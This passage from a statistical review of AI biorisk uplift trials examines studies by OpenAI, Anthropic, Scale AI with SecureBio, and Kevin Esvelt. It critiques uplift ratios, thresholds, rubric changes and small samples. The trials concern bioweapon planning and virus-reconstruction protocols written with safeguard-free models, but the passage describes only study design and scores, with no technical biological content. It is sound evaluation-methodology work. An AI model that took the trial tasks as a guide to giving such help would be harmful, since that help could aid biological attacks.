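The corrected test would miss a gain of this size almost nine times out of ten. Raising the significance threshold from 5% to 20% would avoid 23 misses for every 100 dangerous models but add 15 false alarms for every 100 harmless ones. If one model in ten were dangerous, the looser test would be worthwhile as long as a miss was at least six times as bad as a false alarm. If one in 100 were dangerous, a miss would have to be more than 60 times as bad.

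The case for looser tests is therefore strong when the danger is a pandemic, but false alarms delay useful models, and developers who see many of them may start to ignore the test. A larger trial reduces both false alarms and missed effects. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend making trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest worrying effect. For a gain of 0.88 and a one-sided 5% test, this would take about 65 experts per arm instead of 25.

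They also advise researchers to report p-values with and without correction, because Bonferroni's method can hide real risks. Gupta and colleagues instead made a Bonferroni-corrected result a condition for finding material uplift. This makes sense for researchers who want to be confident that an uplift they report is real, but it makes a finding of no material uplift less reassuring, because stricter tests miss more real effects.

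Supporting a claim of safety requires a different test. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing, in which researchers first decide how large a gain would matter and then check whether the data rule it out. If a gain of one point would matter, the trial can't rule it out for the experts. With a standard deviation of 1.5, the 90% interval that the test uses runs from about 0.2 to 1.6 points for them. The students' interval runs from about −0.5 to just under 1, so the trial narrowly rules out a one-point gain for them. It wouldn't if the standard deviation were 1.7, and the students' result applies only to a model that refused some of their questions.

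These intervals don't support OpenAI's headline that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift", which presents the best estimate as an upper limit. The data are consistent with a true gain for experts of 1.5 points, almost twice the observed gain. According to Marcus, Bloomberg then reported that GPT-4 posed "at most" a slight risk of helping people create biological threats.

### Choosing the line before seeing the scores

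Analysts worried about missing a danger can end up searching the data until something looks alarming. Four possible danger thresholds, five tasks and two cohorts give 40 comparisons of high-score counts. Picking the most striking of the four thresholds for a single task could raise the false alarm rate from 5% to as much as 20%, and picking the most striking task as well would raise it further. This is another reason to treat the fourfold result for formulation as a lead to follow up.

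The same freedom to choose the line can also make a model look safe. A developer that set its line at 9 would have found almost nobody above it on four of the five tasks, with or without GPT-4, and could have reported that the model created no additional high scorers. OpenAI published the results for all four lines, which made this kind of selection easier to detect.

Fixing the criteria in advance, as Gupta and colleagues did, controls false alarms but doesn't show where to set the thresholds. OpenAI said it did not know how much extra access to information would be dangerous, and expected the answer to change as laboratory technology became easier to obtain. Gupta and colleagues chose some of their thresholds after talking to specialists, but based the threshold for a plan's likelihood of success on how often known historical attempts had led to actual attacks.

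## Uplift ratios in Anthropic's planning trials and a 2026 benchmark study

OpenAI set its threshold for concern as a score, while Anthropic has also set thresholds as uplift ratios. In May 2025, Anthropic reported that trial participants planning a biological attack with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet. In 2026, a team from Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities reported that AI made novices 4.16 times as accurate on biology tasks. Both figures compare averages, so neither shows how much the best participants gained.

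### Anthropic's trials with non-experts

Anthropic reported its first results in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the safety document that accompanied the model. It ran one trial with its own staff and another with outside participants from a contractor, Sepal AI. Participants had 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the AI group also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Participants could use any software but received no coaching in prompting. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

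For the Claude 4 models, Anthropic repeated the design with groups of 8 to 10 people from Sepal AI and another contractor, Mercor. The AI groups could also use Claude's research tool and its extended thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering.

The trials were meant to test whether a model could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use weapons of this kind. Anthropic applies stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), to models that could.

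| Model and participants | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Sepal AI | 24% ± 9% | 50% ± 21% | 2.1 | 26 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic staff | 27% ± 9% | 57% ± 20% | 2.1 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, contractors | 25% ± 13% | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 4, contractors | 25% ± 13% | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 | 38 |

The rounded averages for Opus 4 give a ratio of 2.52, so the published 2.53 presumably comes from unrounded scores. The Sonnet 4 group used an early version of the model that Anthropic thought was probably less capable, so the group's ratio of 1.70 may be too low.

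Participants in the Sonnet 3.7 trials also used different models. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) reports that the Sepal AI participants used two preview versions, and describes only one of them as designed to be helpful-only. The staff used either another preview version or the production version of the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Sonnet 4 had a higher uplift ratio than Sonnet 3.7 when both were scored with the same rubric. The table shows the reverse because Deloitte changed its rubric between the two rounds. Under the new rubric, the ratio for Sonnet 3.7 fell from about 2.1 to 1.53.

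Changing a rubric can greatly change the ratio. If a control group averages 10 and an AI group averages 40, the ratio is 4. If the graders then add 20 marks for easy items that everyone gets right, the averages become 30 and 60 and the ratio falls to 2, although the gain remains 30 points. Deloitte may have changed its rubric in some other way, but ratios from different rubrics are still not comparable.

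### An acceptable ratio and an unreachable one

Anthropic's threat analysis put the limit of acceptable risk at a ratio of 2.8 and the start of significant additional risk at 5. Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below both, but Anthropic judged it close enough that it could not rule out needing ASL-3 safeguards, so it released the model with them as a precaution.

That caution is justified because the groups were small. Anthropic did not define the "±" in its results, and the uncertainty in the ratio depends on its meaning. The calculations below assume nine people per group.

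| If "±13%" is | Approximate 95% interval for Opus 4's ratio |
|---|---|
| the standard deviation of people's scores | 1.8 to 3.6 |
| half the width of a 95% confidence interval | 1.4 to 4.4 |
| the standard error of the average | 0.8 to 7.6 |

The standard deviation is the most natural reading, and all three intervals include 2.8, so the trial could not show that Opus 4's true ratio was acceptable by Anthropic's own standard.

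Most of this uncertainty comes from the control group, because its average is the ratio's denominator and is low enough that a small change has a large effect. If one control participant had scored 27 points lower, the group would have averaged 22 instead of 25, and Opus 4's ratio would have been 2.9, over the limit. The AI group's average would have had to rise by about nine points to produce the same ratio, or roughly 80 points in total across its nine members.

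The upper threshold, a ratio of 5, can be reached only when the control group averages 20% or less, because scores cannot exceed 100%. None of Anthropic's three control averages was that low. With the control average of 25%, a ratio of 5 would require an average score of 125%.

For the Claude 4 models, Anthropic added an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If this means a gain of 80 points, it was also out of reach, since the control group averaged 25% and the AI group would have needed to average 105%. It may instead mean an average score of 80%, which Anthropic had pre-registered as a sign of ASL-3 capability in the Sonnet 3.7 trials. On that reading, it was the only one of the two upper thresholds that a model could have reached, and an AI group that averaged 80% would have had a ratio of 3.2.

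Anthropic originally derived its uplift ratios for a "real-world" trial, where they make more sense. If an attacker's chance of success rises from 1% to 5% and nothing else changes, the expected number of successful attacks rises fivefold. Anthropic applied similar limits to written plans to be conservative, since writing a plan doesn't require hands-on skill, access to materials or persistence.

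But a rubric score doesn't measure a plan's chance of success. A plan that scores 60% isn't necessarily three times as likely to work as one that scores 20%, and both may be certain to fail. In the Claude 4 trial, every participant in every group made at least one critical failure. The number of plans without critical failures was therefore zero both with and without AI, so it can't be used to calculate an uplift ratio.

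The number of critical failures in a plan is more informative than whether it had any. Anthropic later wrote that plans from the Claude 4 groups, especially the Opus 4 group, had substantially fewer critical failures than plans from the control group. A plan with fewer failures would need less correction before it could work, so this result is probably more relevant to an attack than the ratio of 2.53.

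### Why the ratio can't describe the best person

Help can multiply a person's score on a 100-point scale by 2.53 only if they would have scored 39.5 or less without it (100 ÷ 2.53 = 39.5). If control scores followed a bell curve with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 13, about one person in eight would score above that level without help. In a group of nine, that is roughly one person, the one who matters most for studying the upper tail.

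Opus 4 must therefore have helped different people by different factors, unless nobody in the group would have scored above 39.5 alone. The ratio of averages is itself an average of these personal factors, weighted by what each person would have scored without AI. Suppose person *i* would score *u*ᵢ alone and AI multiplies that score by *r*ᵢ. Then:

ratio of averages = (*u*₁*r*₁ + *u*₂*r*₂ + … + *u*ₙ*r*ₙ) ÷ (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ)

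Different individual gains can produce the same average. Suppose three people would score 10, 20 and 45 alone, for an average of 25. If they score 70, 74 and 45 with AI, their average is 63, as it was with Opus 4, but the strongest person has gained nothing. If they score 40, 49 and 100, the average is again 63, but the strongest person has more than doubled their score. The averages from Anthropic's trials can't distinguish these cases because each person worked either with Claude or without it.

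A common way to fill this gap is to assume that everyone gained as much as the average participant. The predictions are very different depending on whether that means multiplying each score by the same factor or adding the same number of points.

| Score without AI | Score if AI multiplies it by 2.53 | Score if AI adds 38 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 48 |
| 25 | 63 | 63 |
| 39.5 | 100 | 77.5 |
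| 60 | Impossible | 98 |
| 80 | Impossible | Impossible |

The two assumptions agree only at the control average. Adding points predicts a larger improvement than multiplying for people below that average and a smaller one for people above it, until scores reach the top of the scale. A person who goes from 60 to 98 gains the same 38 points as the average participant and ends with a nearly perfect plan, but their ratio is only 1.6.

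An uplift ratio leaves out the spread of scores, which also matters. If nine scores follow a bell curve, the highest is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above the average. If "±" means the standard deviation, the best plan would be expected to score around 82 in the Opus 4 group and around 87 among Anthropic staff with AI in the earlier trials, where the average was lower but the scores varied more. These two estimates can't be compared directly because the rubric changed, but they illustrate how a group with a higher average and a higher ratio can have a lower top score.

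### The participant who scored 91%

The actual best score among Anthropic's staff was 91%, the only individual score Anthropic singled out in its text. Assuming nine people and a standard deviation of 20, a group averaging 57% would have at least one person score that high about one time in three. So 91% was a good result but not a very unlikely one, and it could not be inferred from the ratio of 2.1.

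The score also exceeded the pre-registered 80% threshold, but did not trigger it because Anthropic had set it for the group's average. An average is suitable for testing whether a model reliably helps ordinary people, but not for addressing concerns about the highest scorers.

Another reason Anthropic gave for not being alarmed was that even the highest-scoring plan written with the model contained critical mistakes that would have made it fail in the real world. No participant in either Sonnet 3.7 trial wrote a convincing plan without such mistakes.

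A plan can score 91% and still be certain to fail if the rubric awards marks step by step. Someone who gets nine of ten equally weighted steps right scores 90%, but if the tenth is essential, the plan still fails. RAND reduced this problem by multiplying its two component scores, so a low score on either one lowered the total. How close Anthropic's 91% plan came to working depends on how easily its writer could have found and fixed the mistakes, which Anthropic didn't discuss. Epoch AI, a research organisation, has complained more broadly that the methods and results of most AI biorisk evaluations are often very opaque, perhaps partly to keep dangerous information private.

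In a 2026 Hacker News comment, the user lebovic, who claimed to have taken part in the internal Sonnet 3.7 trial, wrote that "one non-expert got huge uplift from the model". The comment cites page 25 of an Anthropic document, and the 91% score appears on page 25 of the Sonnet 3.7 system card, so lebovic probably meant the participant with that score.

This anecdote can't establish the size of the person's uplift, because nobody knows what they would have scored without Claude. If they would have matched the staff control average of 27%, Claude multiplied their score by 3.4. If they would have scored 40%, about the best score one might expect from a control group of nine, the factor was 2.3. They could also have been unusually good at using Claude, or unusually lucky in the parts of the plan they chose to develop. The anecdote is still useful because it adds that the person was not an expert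 in the subject. If that is right, the top of this trial's range, like the top of RAND's, did not consist of specialists.

### The fourfold figure from 2026

Anthropic's trials tested one developer's models on one kind of task with very small groups. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tried to improve on all three in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. ("In silico" means on a computer rather than in a laboratory.) The team came mainly from Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. They gave novices questions and problems from eight biology benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The AI arm could use several models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and compare their answers. The control arm could use the internet but was told to avoid AI-written search results.

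The study had 57 participants. Ten people from mostly non-scientific backgrounds answered the written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, with scientific or technical degrees and some programming experience, each typically did one long coding task, either with AI or without it. The alternating design removes much of the difference in ability between the arms, an advantage over Anthropic's trials. But the written benchmark results come from only ten people, some of whom may have been better than average with chatbots, since part of the sample had experience testing language models or writing prompts.

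Zhang and colleagues reported that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as controls (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also reported that, after statistical adjustment, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Those two accuracies give a ratio of about 3.4, not 4.16.

The likely explanation is that 4.16 is an odds ratio, which is how Zhang and colleagues label its interval. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. At 5% accuracy, the odds are 5 ÷ 95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or 18% accuracy. Converting the interval the same way gives a range of about 12% to 27%.

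The odds ratio is close to the ratio of accuracies when accuracy is low, but much larger when accuracy is high. Increases from 2% to 8% and from 20% to 80% are both fourfold, but their odds ratios are 4.3 and 16. With 100 people in each arm, the first increase means six more successes and the second means 60. A reader told only "four times as accurate" can't tell which occurred. The 2026 result, about 12 extra correct answers per 100, was much closer to the first.

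Individual benchmarks show how the two measures can rank the same results differently.

| Benchmark | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | 22.6 |
| ABC-Bench, one of three coding tasks | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | 61.1 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | 30.9 |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 | −4.8 |

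The virology test has the largest ratio, but novices with AI still got nearly three-quarters of its questions wrong. Its ratio is large mainly because the control arm scored almost nothing. The ABC-Bench task has a smaller ratio, but its gain is nearly three times the virology test's, and people with AI usually succeeded at it. Another ABC-Bench task has no ratio because both arms scored zero.

Long-Form Virology was the one benchmark where AI did not help. Zhang and colleagues suggest that both arms had too much help already, because everyone received the published paper on which the task was based. The control arm scored 58% with the paper, so the uplift ratio could be no more than 1.7. The comparison also had flaws, such as instructions that omitted one required section of the answer.

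### Novices with AI against experts without it

Zhang and colleagues had scores from human experts for four of the eight benchmarks. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of these, including the Virology Capabilities Test (27.7% against 22.2%) and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (41.3% against 31.0%). The experts scored higher on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, 32.5% against 25.3%.

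These comparisons are not decisive. The virology test had 60 questions with two participants assigned to each, so the AI arm gave at most 120 answers. A score of 27.7% from 120 answers has a standard error of about four percentage points, and the novices led by 5.5 points. Their lead on the pathogen test is stronger evidence, at nearly two standard errors. Because the same ten people answered all the written questions, the true uncertainty is larger on both tests.

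The experts also had less time. They spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question, while novices could take up to an hour and a half. The extra time could have accounted for some of the novices' advantage, but it can't have accounted for most of it, because the control arm had the same 90-minute limit and scored 5.1% on the virology test.

More importantly for the study of skilled attackers, the experts had the internet but no AI. The result shows that a novice with AI can match an expert without it on these questions. It doesn't show how well experts would do with the same models, because no expert group used them. Zhang and colleagues charted the average for the top half of performers in each group alongside the overall average, but those participants were grouped by score rather than expertise.

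### When the model outscores its user

The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, novices with AI averaged 25.3%, and the models working alone scored 49.2%. On LAB-Bench, which tests practical research skills, the figures were 42.2% and 60.5%. Someone who copied the right model's answers would have outscored most of the novices.

Zhang and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, but participants had understandable reasons not to defer. About 83% tried to check the models' answers, and about half expressed doubt about which model to believe when the answers differed. Novices are poorly equipped to settle such disagreements. Participants with AI who said they were 100% confident were right only about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for equally confident controls.

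The comparison slightly favors the models, because the best one was picked after the scores were known. A novice would have had to guess which one it was. On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, the novices scored 41.3%, about the same as the models' average of 41.1%.

Novices beat the best model on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult general benchmark, by 27.8% to 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that people contribute something on open-ended questions. But the researchers stopped collecting data for that benchmark early because a few participants had found the questions posted in full online, so searching may explain part of the lead. Novices also outscored the average model on Long-Form Virology, where two of the four models refused most or all of the prompts and received zeros for those refusals.

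Scale AI concluded in its summary that risk depends on both a model's capability and how well people use it. The average novice's score reflects both, so an uplift ratio based on it can understate what the same model would give to someone who used it better. In a comment, lebovic similarly calls such evaluations a lower bound on what people can get out of a model. That argument is limited because a benchmark question has one correct answer to copy, while an attack plan requires someone to combine many answers and notice when they conflict.

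Copying would also narrow the differences between people. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, a typical expert who copied the best model would go from 32.5% to 49.2%, a ratio of 1.5. A novice who copied it would start lower but finish with the same score, so the novice's ratio would be larger. Ratios would then differ only because people started at different levels, and a strong participant would be no more dangerous than a weak one.

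Experts could end up ahead only if they added something to the model's answers, for example by catching its errors. Trials with novices can't show whether experts do this, and Anthropic later tested it with PhD biologists.

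## Trials in which every participant was an expert biologist

Biologists with PhDs wrote much better laboratory protocols with Anthropic's models than with the internet alone. However, Anthropic has not reported any protocol that would have worked, and a newer model improved the average protocol but not the best one. These trials cannot show whether experts gain more from AI than other people do, because only experts took part.

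### What a trial of experts can answer

A trial that recruits only experts and randomly assigns some of them to use AI shows whether AI helps experts. To learn whether AI helps experts more than it helps novices, researchers need both groups to do the same task with the same model. OpenAI's 2024 trial included both groups but gave them different versions of GPT-4.

When a trial recruits only experts, researchers decide who counts as an expert before anyone is scored, and every participant contributes to the comparison of experts across arms. A mixed trial of 20 people might include only ten experts, with five in each arm.

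Because these trials tested only experts, they can't show whether AI helped experts more or less than it would have helped novices. If PhD biologists doubled their scores with AI, students might have tripled theirs on the same task, or gained nothing.

The meaning of "expert" also varies. Anthropic specified that the biologists who tested Claude Mythos Preview had no background in bioweapons or biodefence. In the system card for the later Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic called teams "non-expert" even though they included a PhD biologist. So the best participant in one of these trials is the best of about ten well-trained scientists, who may never have worked on the kind of problem they faced.

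### The virology protocol trials

Anthropic has run trials with several models in which PhD-level biologists write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a virus that is difficult to make. Some have Claude and the others have only the internet. Deloitte designed the trial and its rubric. For Mythos Preview, the rubric had 96 points and 18 "critical-failure gates", each for a mistake that would ruin the procedure. The score gives credit for partial work, and the number of critical failures shows how far a protocol is from working.

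| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with the model | 10 | 10 | 12 |
| Biologists with the internet only | 11 | 6 | 6 |
| Days allowed | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Average score with the model (maximum 1) | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Average critical failures with the model | 5.8 | 6.6 | 4.3 |
| Fewest critical failures with the model | Not stated | 2 | 2 |

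All these participants had 16 hours to work. The six people in the last two columns are the same control group, which Anthropic compared with both models. The Mythos Preview trial had 28 people, ten of whom used Opus 4.6. A published count of 33 apparently includes five runs in which the model worked alone.

Anthropic doesn't report how it recruited the biologists, how it assigned them to groups, the standard deviations, or how many critical failures the control groups made. The missing information about assignment matters most for Mythos Preview, because the Opus 4.6 group had already appeared in the Opus 4.6 system card, with the same average of 6.6 failures. If the six control participants also came from that earlier round, participants weren't randomly assigned to the control and Mythos Preview groups, and a difference in recruitment could look like an effect of the model.

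Before the Opus 4.5 trial, Anthropic said it would treat an uplift ratio above 2, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures, as an important signal. The ratio was 1.97. Dividing the Opus 4.5 group's average score of 0.668 by 1.97 gives a control average of about 0.34, so the ratio would have passed 2 if one of the 11 control participants had scored about six percentage points lower.

The time limit had a larger effect. In the earlier trial with Claude Opus 4, both groups had two days instead of four, and the control average works out to about 0.27. Opus 4.5's ratio would have been 2.4 against that group. Anthropic was right to compare each model with its own control group, but the ratio depends heavily on how long the people without AI had to search.

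In the next system card, Anthropic restated the Opus 4.5 average as 0.61 and its critical failures as 5.6, without explaining the change. If the control average stayed at 0.34, the ratio between them would fall to 1.8. People using the newer Opus 4.6 did worse on both measures, perhaps because they had one day less. With about ten people per group, differences between rounds can easily hide differences between models.

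### The best protocols and the average

The average number of critical failures fell from 6.6 with Opus 4.6 to 4.3 with Mythos Preview, but the best protocol in each group had two. The Opus 4.6 user who had only two may have been unusually able or lucky. Without the best result from the control group, it's impossible to tell how much AI improved the best protocols.

A trial of this size would probably have found no flawless protocol even if such protocols were possible. If the 18 gates were equally hard and failures were independent, a biologist who averaged 4.3 failures would have a 0.7% chance of passing every gate, and a group of 12 would produce a flawless protocol only about 8% of the time.

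The same calculation shows a problem with using the average as a warning. Starting with Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered its limit from an average of 4.5 failures to 1.8, saying the lower figure better reflects the obstacles people meet in a laboratory. Mythos Preview's average of 4.3 would have crossed the old limit. The new limit is more relevant because a single critical failure is enough to ruin the work. But at an average of 1.8, each biologist would have a 15% chance of writing a flawless protocol, and a group of 12 would produce at least one about 86% of the time. Somebody would therefore probably write a flawless protocol before the average crossed the limit. Counting flawless protocols separately would avoid this problem.

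Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview alone five times, with more tools than the biologists had. These runs averaged 4.0 critical failures, slightly fewer than the biologists who used the model. The runs scored between the 50th and 83rd percentiles of the biologists' scores, so about six of the 12 biologists scored below every solo run and two scored above all of them.

The top two biologists might have corrected the model's mistakes. But with 12 biologists and only five runs of the model alone, biologists would take the top two places 49% of the time even if they made no difference. They would take all six of the bottom places only about 7% of the time, so the trial gives somewhat better evidence that some PhD biologists get less out of the model than it can produce alone.

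### Three ways to state the same gain

Anthropic put the average scores from the Mythos Preview trial in a chart rather than in its text. One reading of the chart gives 0.64 for biologists with the model and 0.37 for the control group. The gain can take three forms:

- The ratio is 0.64 ÷ 0.37 = 1.73.
- The difference is 0.64 − 0.37 = 0.27, or 27 percentage points.
- The share of the remaining gap that AI closed is 0.27 ÷ 0.63 = 43%, because the control group missed 0.63 of the marks.

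The choice can change which model looks most helpful. In the table below, the control averages for the first three models are each average score divided by the ratio Anthropic published. Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview share a control average of 0.37.

| Model | Control | With model | Ratio | Difference | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 1.32 | 0.10 | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 1.82 | 0.22 | 31% |
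| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.34 | 0.67 | 1.97 | 0.33 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 1.41 | 0.15 | 24% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.37 | 0.64 | 1.73 | 0.27 | 43% |

Mythos Preview helped biologists more than Opus 4 did, as measured by the difference between assisted and control scores and by the share of the gap closed. Critical failures were also lower, averaging 4.3 with Mythos Preview and 8.4 with Opus 4. Opus 4 had the higher ratio of assisted to control scores, mainly because its control group had less time and scored lower.

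An unofficial summary of the system card, *Section 2*, gives the control average in the same chart as 0.27. This figure may come from the older control group from the Opus 4.5 trial, which Anthropic also included. Using 0.27 instead of 0.37 would raise the ratio from 1.73 to 2.37 and the share of the gap closed from 43% to 51%.

As with Opus 4's non-experts, multiplying by the average ratio or adding the average gain gives impossible scores for the strongest people. For someone who would score 0.80 alone, only the gap measure predicts a possible score, 0.89.

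The share of the gap closed is therefore the most useful of the three measures for judging top participants, but it is still a group average. The marks a strong biologist misses may be the hardest ones on the rubric, so a model that mostly helps with the easy marks could close 43% of the gap for the group and almost none of it for the best person. The number of critical failures left in the best protocols is more direct evidence about the best participants than any of the three measures.

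### Trials that asked for new plans

Participants in the protocol trials have to produce a procedure that scientists have already published. Anthropic has also tested whether AI helps biologists come up with something new, and it judged success in those trials partly by how well the best participants did.

To test Opus 4.6, Anthropic split 20 people with PhDs in molecular biology into a group with the model and a group with only the internet. They had up to 20 hours over three days to write detailed reports on new biological workflows. Several experts graded each report, and the graders included former government staff. Anthropic had said in advance that it would consider the result worrying only if the groups differed significantly and at least some participants fully succeeded.

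The group with the model scored about twice as high and produced more high-scoring reports. Graders did not broadly agree that any single plan was highly creative or likely to succeed, so the result did not meet the condition about the best participants. Anthropic's text does not give the size of each group, the average scores, the cutoff for a "high-scoring" report or how many reports in each group reached it. "More" could mean six reports against one or three against two, which would be very different findings about the upper tail.

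In the Mythos Preview trial, ten PhD biologists had up to 16 hours to develop a catastrophic scenario using the model. Anthropic's threshold required only one plan that graders considered both substantially improved by the model and credible to carry out, along with results that stood out from those of earlier models. Graders found no such plan and considered the overall results consistent with those of earlier models.

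A criterion that one person can meet suits a concern about rare, capable people, but it needs a large trial. If 5% of PhD biologists could write such a plan with the model, a group of ten would include none of them 60% of the time, and a trial would need about 59 participants for a 95% chance of including at least one. Anthropic also described no control group for this trial, so the verdict on uplift depended on graders judging how much of each plan came from the model.

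For Mythos 5, Anthropic switched from testing individuals to testing teams of three. Each of the five teams had a PhD biologist, an operational expert and an experienced user of language models, a mix of skills similar to the one RAND had suggested for its teams. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but when Anthropic had their plans stress-tested, every plan had critical gaps. In a separate trial, seven PhD chemists with the model outperformed three with only the internet, although Anthropic's text gives no scores for either group.

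Anthropic did not run a new comparison of biologists with and without AI for Mythos 5 or its successors. It ran no trials with people for Claude Opus 5 because it judged the model no more capable than Mythos 5. For Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September 2026, it studied biologists who all had access to the model.

### Esvelt's prediction study

Trained biologists did not do better with AI in every study. In *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025), Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested whether a model could help biologists recognise a danger that other scientists had worked out but not yet published. The danger was mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules. Esvelt co-wrote a 299-page report on their risks, published in December 2024, and ran the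 study before it came out.

Twelve people with graduate training in biology had one hour to predict what would happen if someone created and released such bacteria. Ten of them, chosen at random, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet and web search, and the other two had only web search. Sonnet then graded the answers against a rubric based on the report.

The ten biologists with AI averaged 28.5 out of 100, and the two without it averaged 43.5. A 2010 magazine article on a related idea scored 36 under the same rubric. The difference was not statistically significant, and a control group of two made significance very unlikely. For estimating a difference between averages, a split of ten and two is about as informative as seven people divided evenly. Six in each group would have given a more precise estimate with the same number of participants.

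The study therefore can't show that AI made biologists worse. Esvelt also questioned the same model, Sonnet, while trying not to reveal anything that the rubric rewarded. After 15 minutes, the model's summary of the conversation scored 80. The smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, questioned the same way, scored 5.

The participants had mostly accepted Sonnet's first claims, including a mistaken argument that the bacteria couldn't grow. Esvelt kept asking for examples and made the model reconsider its answers whether or not they were right. He acknowledged that he also had the advantage of knowing which topics mattered and could avoid dead ends, and he couldn't rule out that his questions had given hints. Sonnet both wrote the summary that scored 80 and graded it, so the score may partly reflect a bias toward text like its own.

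Esvelt proposed that models pass through four stages. At the first, a model can't reason correctly about a new threat even with help from someone who knows the answer. At the second, it can with that person's help. At the third, it needs only an expert who doesn't know the answer, and at the fourth, an unskilled person is enough. He placed Haiku at the first stage and Sonnet at the second, but warned that a model might skip stages. He described the experiment as a case study. The question may have been unusually hard, since all 43 people who wrote the report and an accompanying article had at first doubted that mirror bacteria could thrive in the wild.

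### Do experts gain less, or more?

Experts might gain less from AI because they already know much of what it tells them, or more because they ask better questions and notice wrong answers. Expert-only trials can't settle this directly, but their results are relevant to both ideas.

The PhD biologists in the protocol trials did not already know the material, so the argument that experts gain less from AI did not apply to them. Without AI they earned only about 27% to 37% of the marks, which left a lot of room for improvement. A specialist who reconstructs viruses for a living would presumably start much higher and have less to gain. Anthropic hasn't reported a controlled trial with such specialists.

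The nearest thing to a comparison across skill levels comes from Opus 4, which Anthropic gave to both non-experts and PhD biologists. The non-experts' ratio was 2.53 and the biologists' was 1.82. The control groups had similar averages, 25% and about 27%, so a higher starting score doesn't explain the biologists' smaller ratio, but a harder task might. The non-experts planned how to acquire a weapon while the biologists wrote a laboratory protocol, and each task had its own rubric. The figures are therefore only weak evidence that experts gain less.

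Several specialists who tested Mythos Preview independently told Anthropic that the model helped most in areas the user knew least about. One cautioned that people find it harder to recognise errors outside their own field. If so, a novice may feel greatly helped by an answer that a specialist would reject, so users' own estimates of uplift are poor evidence of who gains most.

Two exercises compared specialists with other biologists more directly. In the first, Anthropic paired six PhD biologists, three plant disease specialists and three general microbiologists, with people skilled in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours with Mythos 5 for a beneficial task, devising a strategy to protect a crop against a hypothetical disease. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on scientific quality and feasibility, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had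 cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. If all six pairs were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. No pair worked without AI, so the exercise also can't show how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without the model, but nobody measured this.

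Anthropic repeated the task with Mythos 5.1 and five biologists, and this time the specialists did slightly better than the generalists. However, the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' work apart, and the best generalist pair beat one specialist pair on every measure. Anthropic and its partner, Frontier Design Group, concluded that the model largely closed the gap between the groups, but that specialists kept a small advantage because they noticed technical details. In one case, they spotted a trade-off that the model hadn't mentioned.

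This small edge fits the idea that experts catch errors. So does Esvelt's result, since people with general training in biology accepted a wrong answer that he would have challenged. In its other tests of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic observed that users who knew how to question the model caught more of its errors, while others carried those errors into their plans. In the chemistry tests of Mythos 5, Anthropic found that people with more expertise got more out of the model. These observations all suggest that expertise helps, but they are not measured gains.

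The two ideas may be compatible, because they can apply to different measures. A rubric with partial credit gives points for filling large gaps in knowledge, and novices have the most gaps to fill. A protocol works only once the last few mistakes are removed, and an expert's judgement should help with that.

The choice of measure can decide who seems to gain more from AI, as an invented example shows. Suppose AI removes 40% of everyone's critical failures and failures occur independently. A novice who would average ten failures now averages six, and an expert who would average 2.5 now averages 1.5.

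| | Chance of a flawless protocol without AI | With AI | Ratio | Extra flawless protocols per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.005% | 0.25% | 55 | 2 |
| Expert | 8% | 22% | 2.7 | 141 |

The novice removes more mistakes and has by far the larger ratio, but the expert's chance of success rises much more. If real failures followed this pattern, a trial could correctly find that novices gained the most even though most of the added danger came from experts.

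Researchers could have every biologist write two comparable protocols, one with AI and one without, and check whether the gain from AI rises or falls with prior knowledge. The trial would need to include specialists in the relevant technique, since PhD biologists from other fields may differ too little in skill to show a trend.

Even then, the results would cover only written work. Anthropic noted that experts still find it difficult to carry out even a perfect protocol, and Active Site's laboratory trial tested that step only with novices.

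## Who finished the work in laboratory trials

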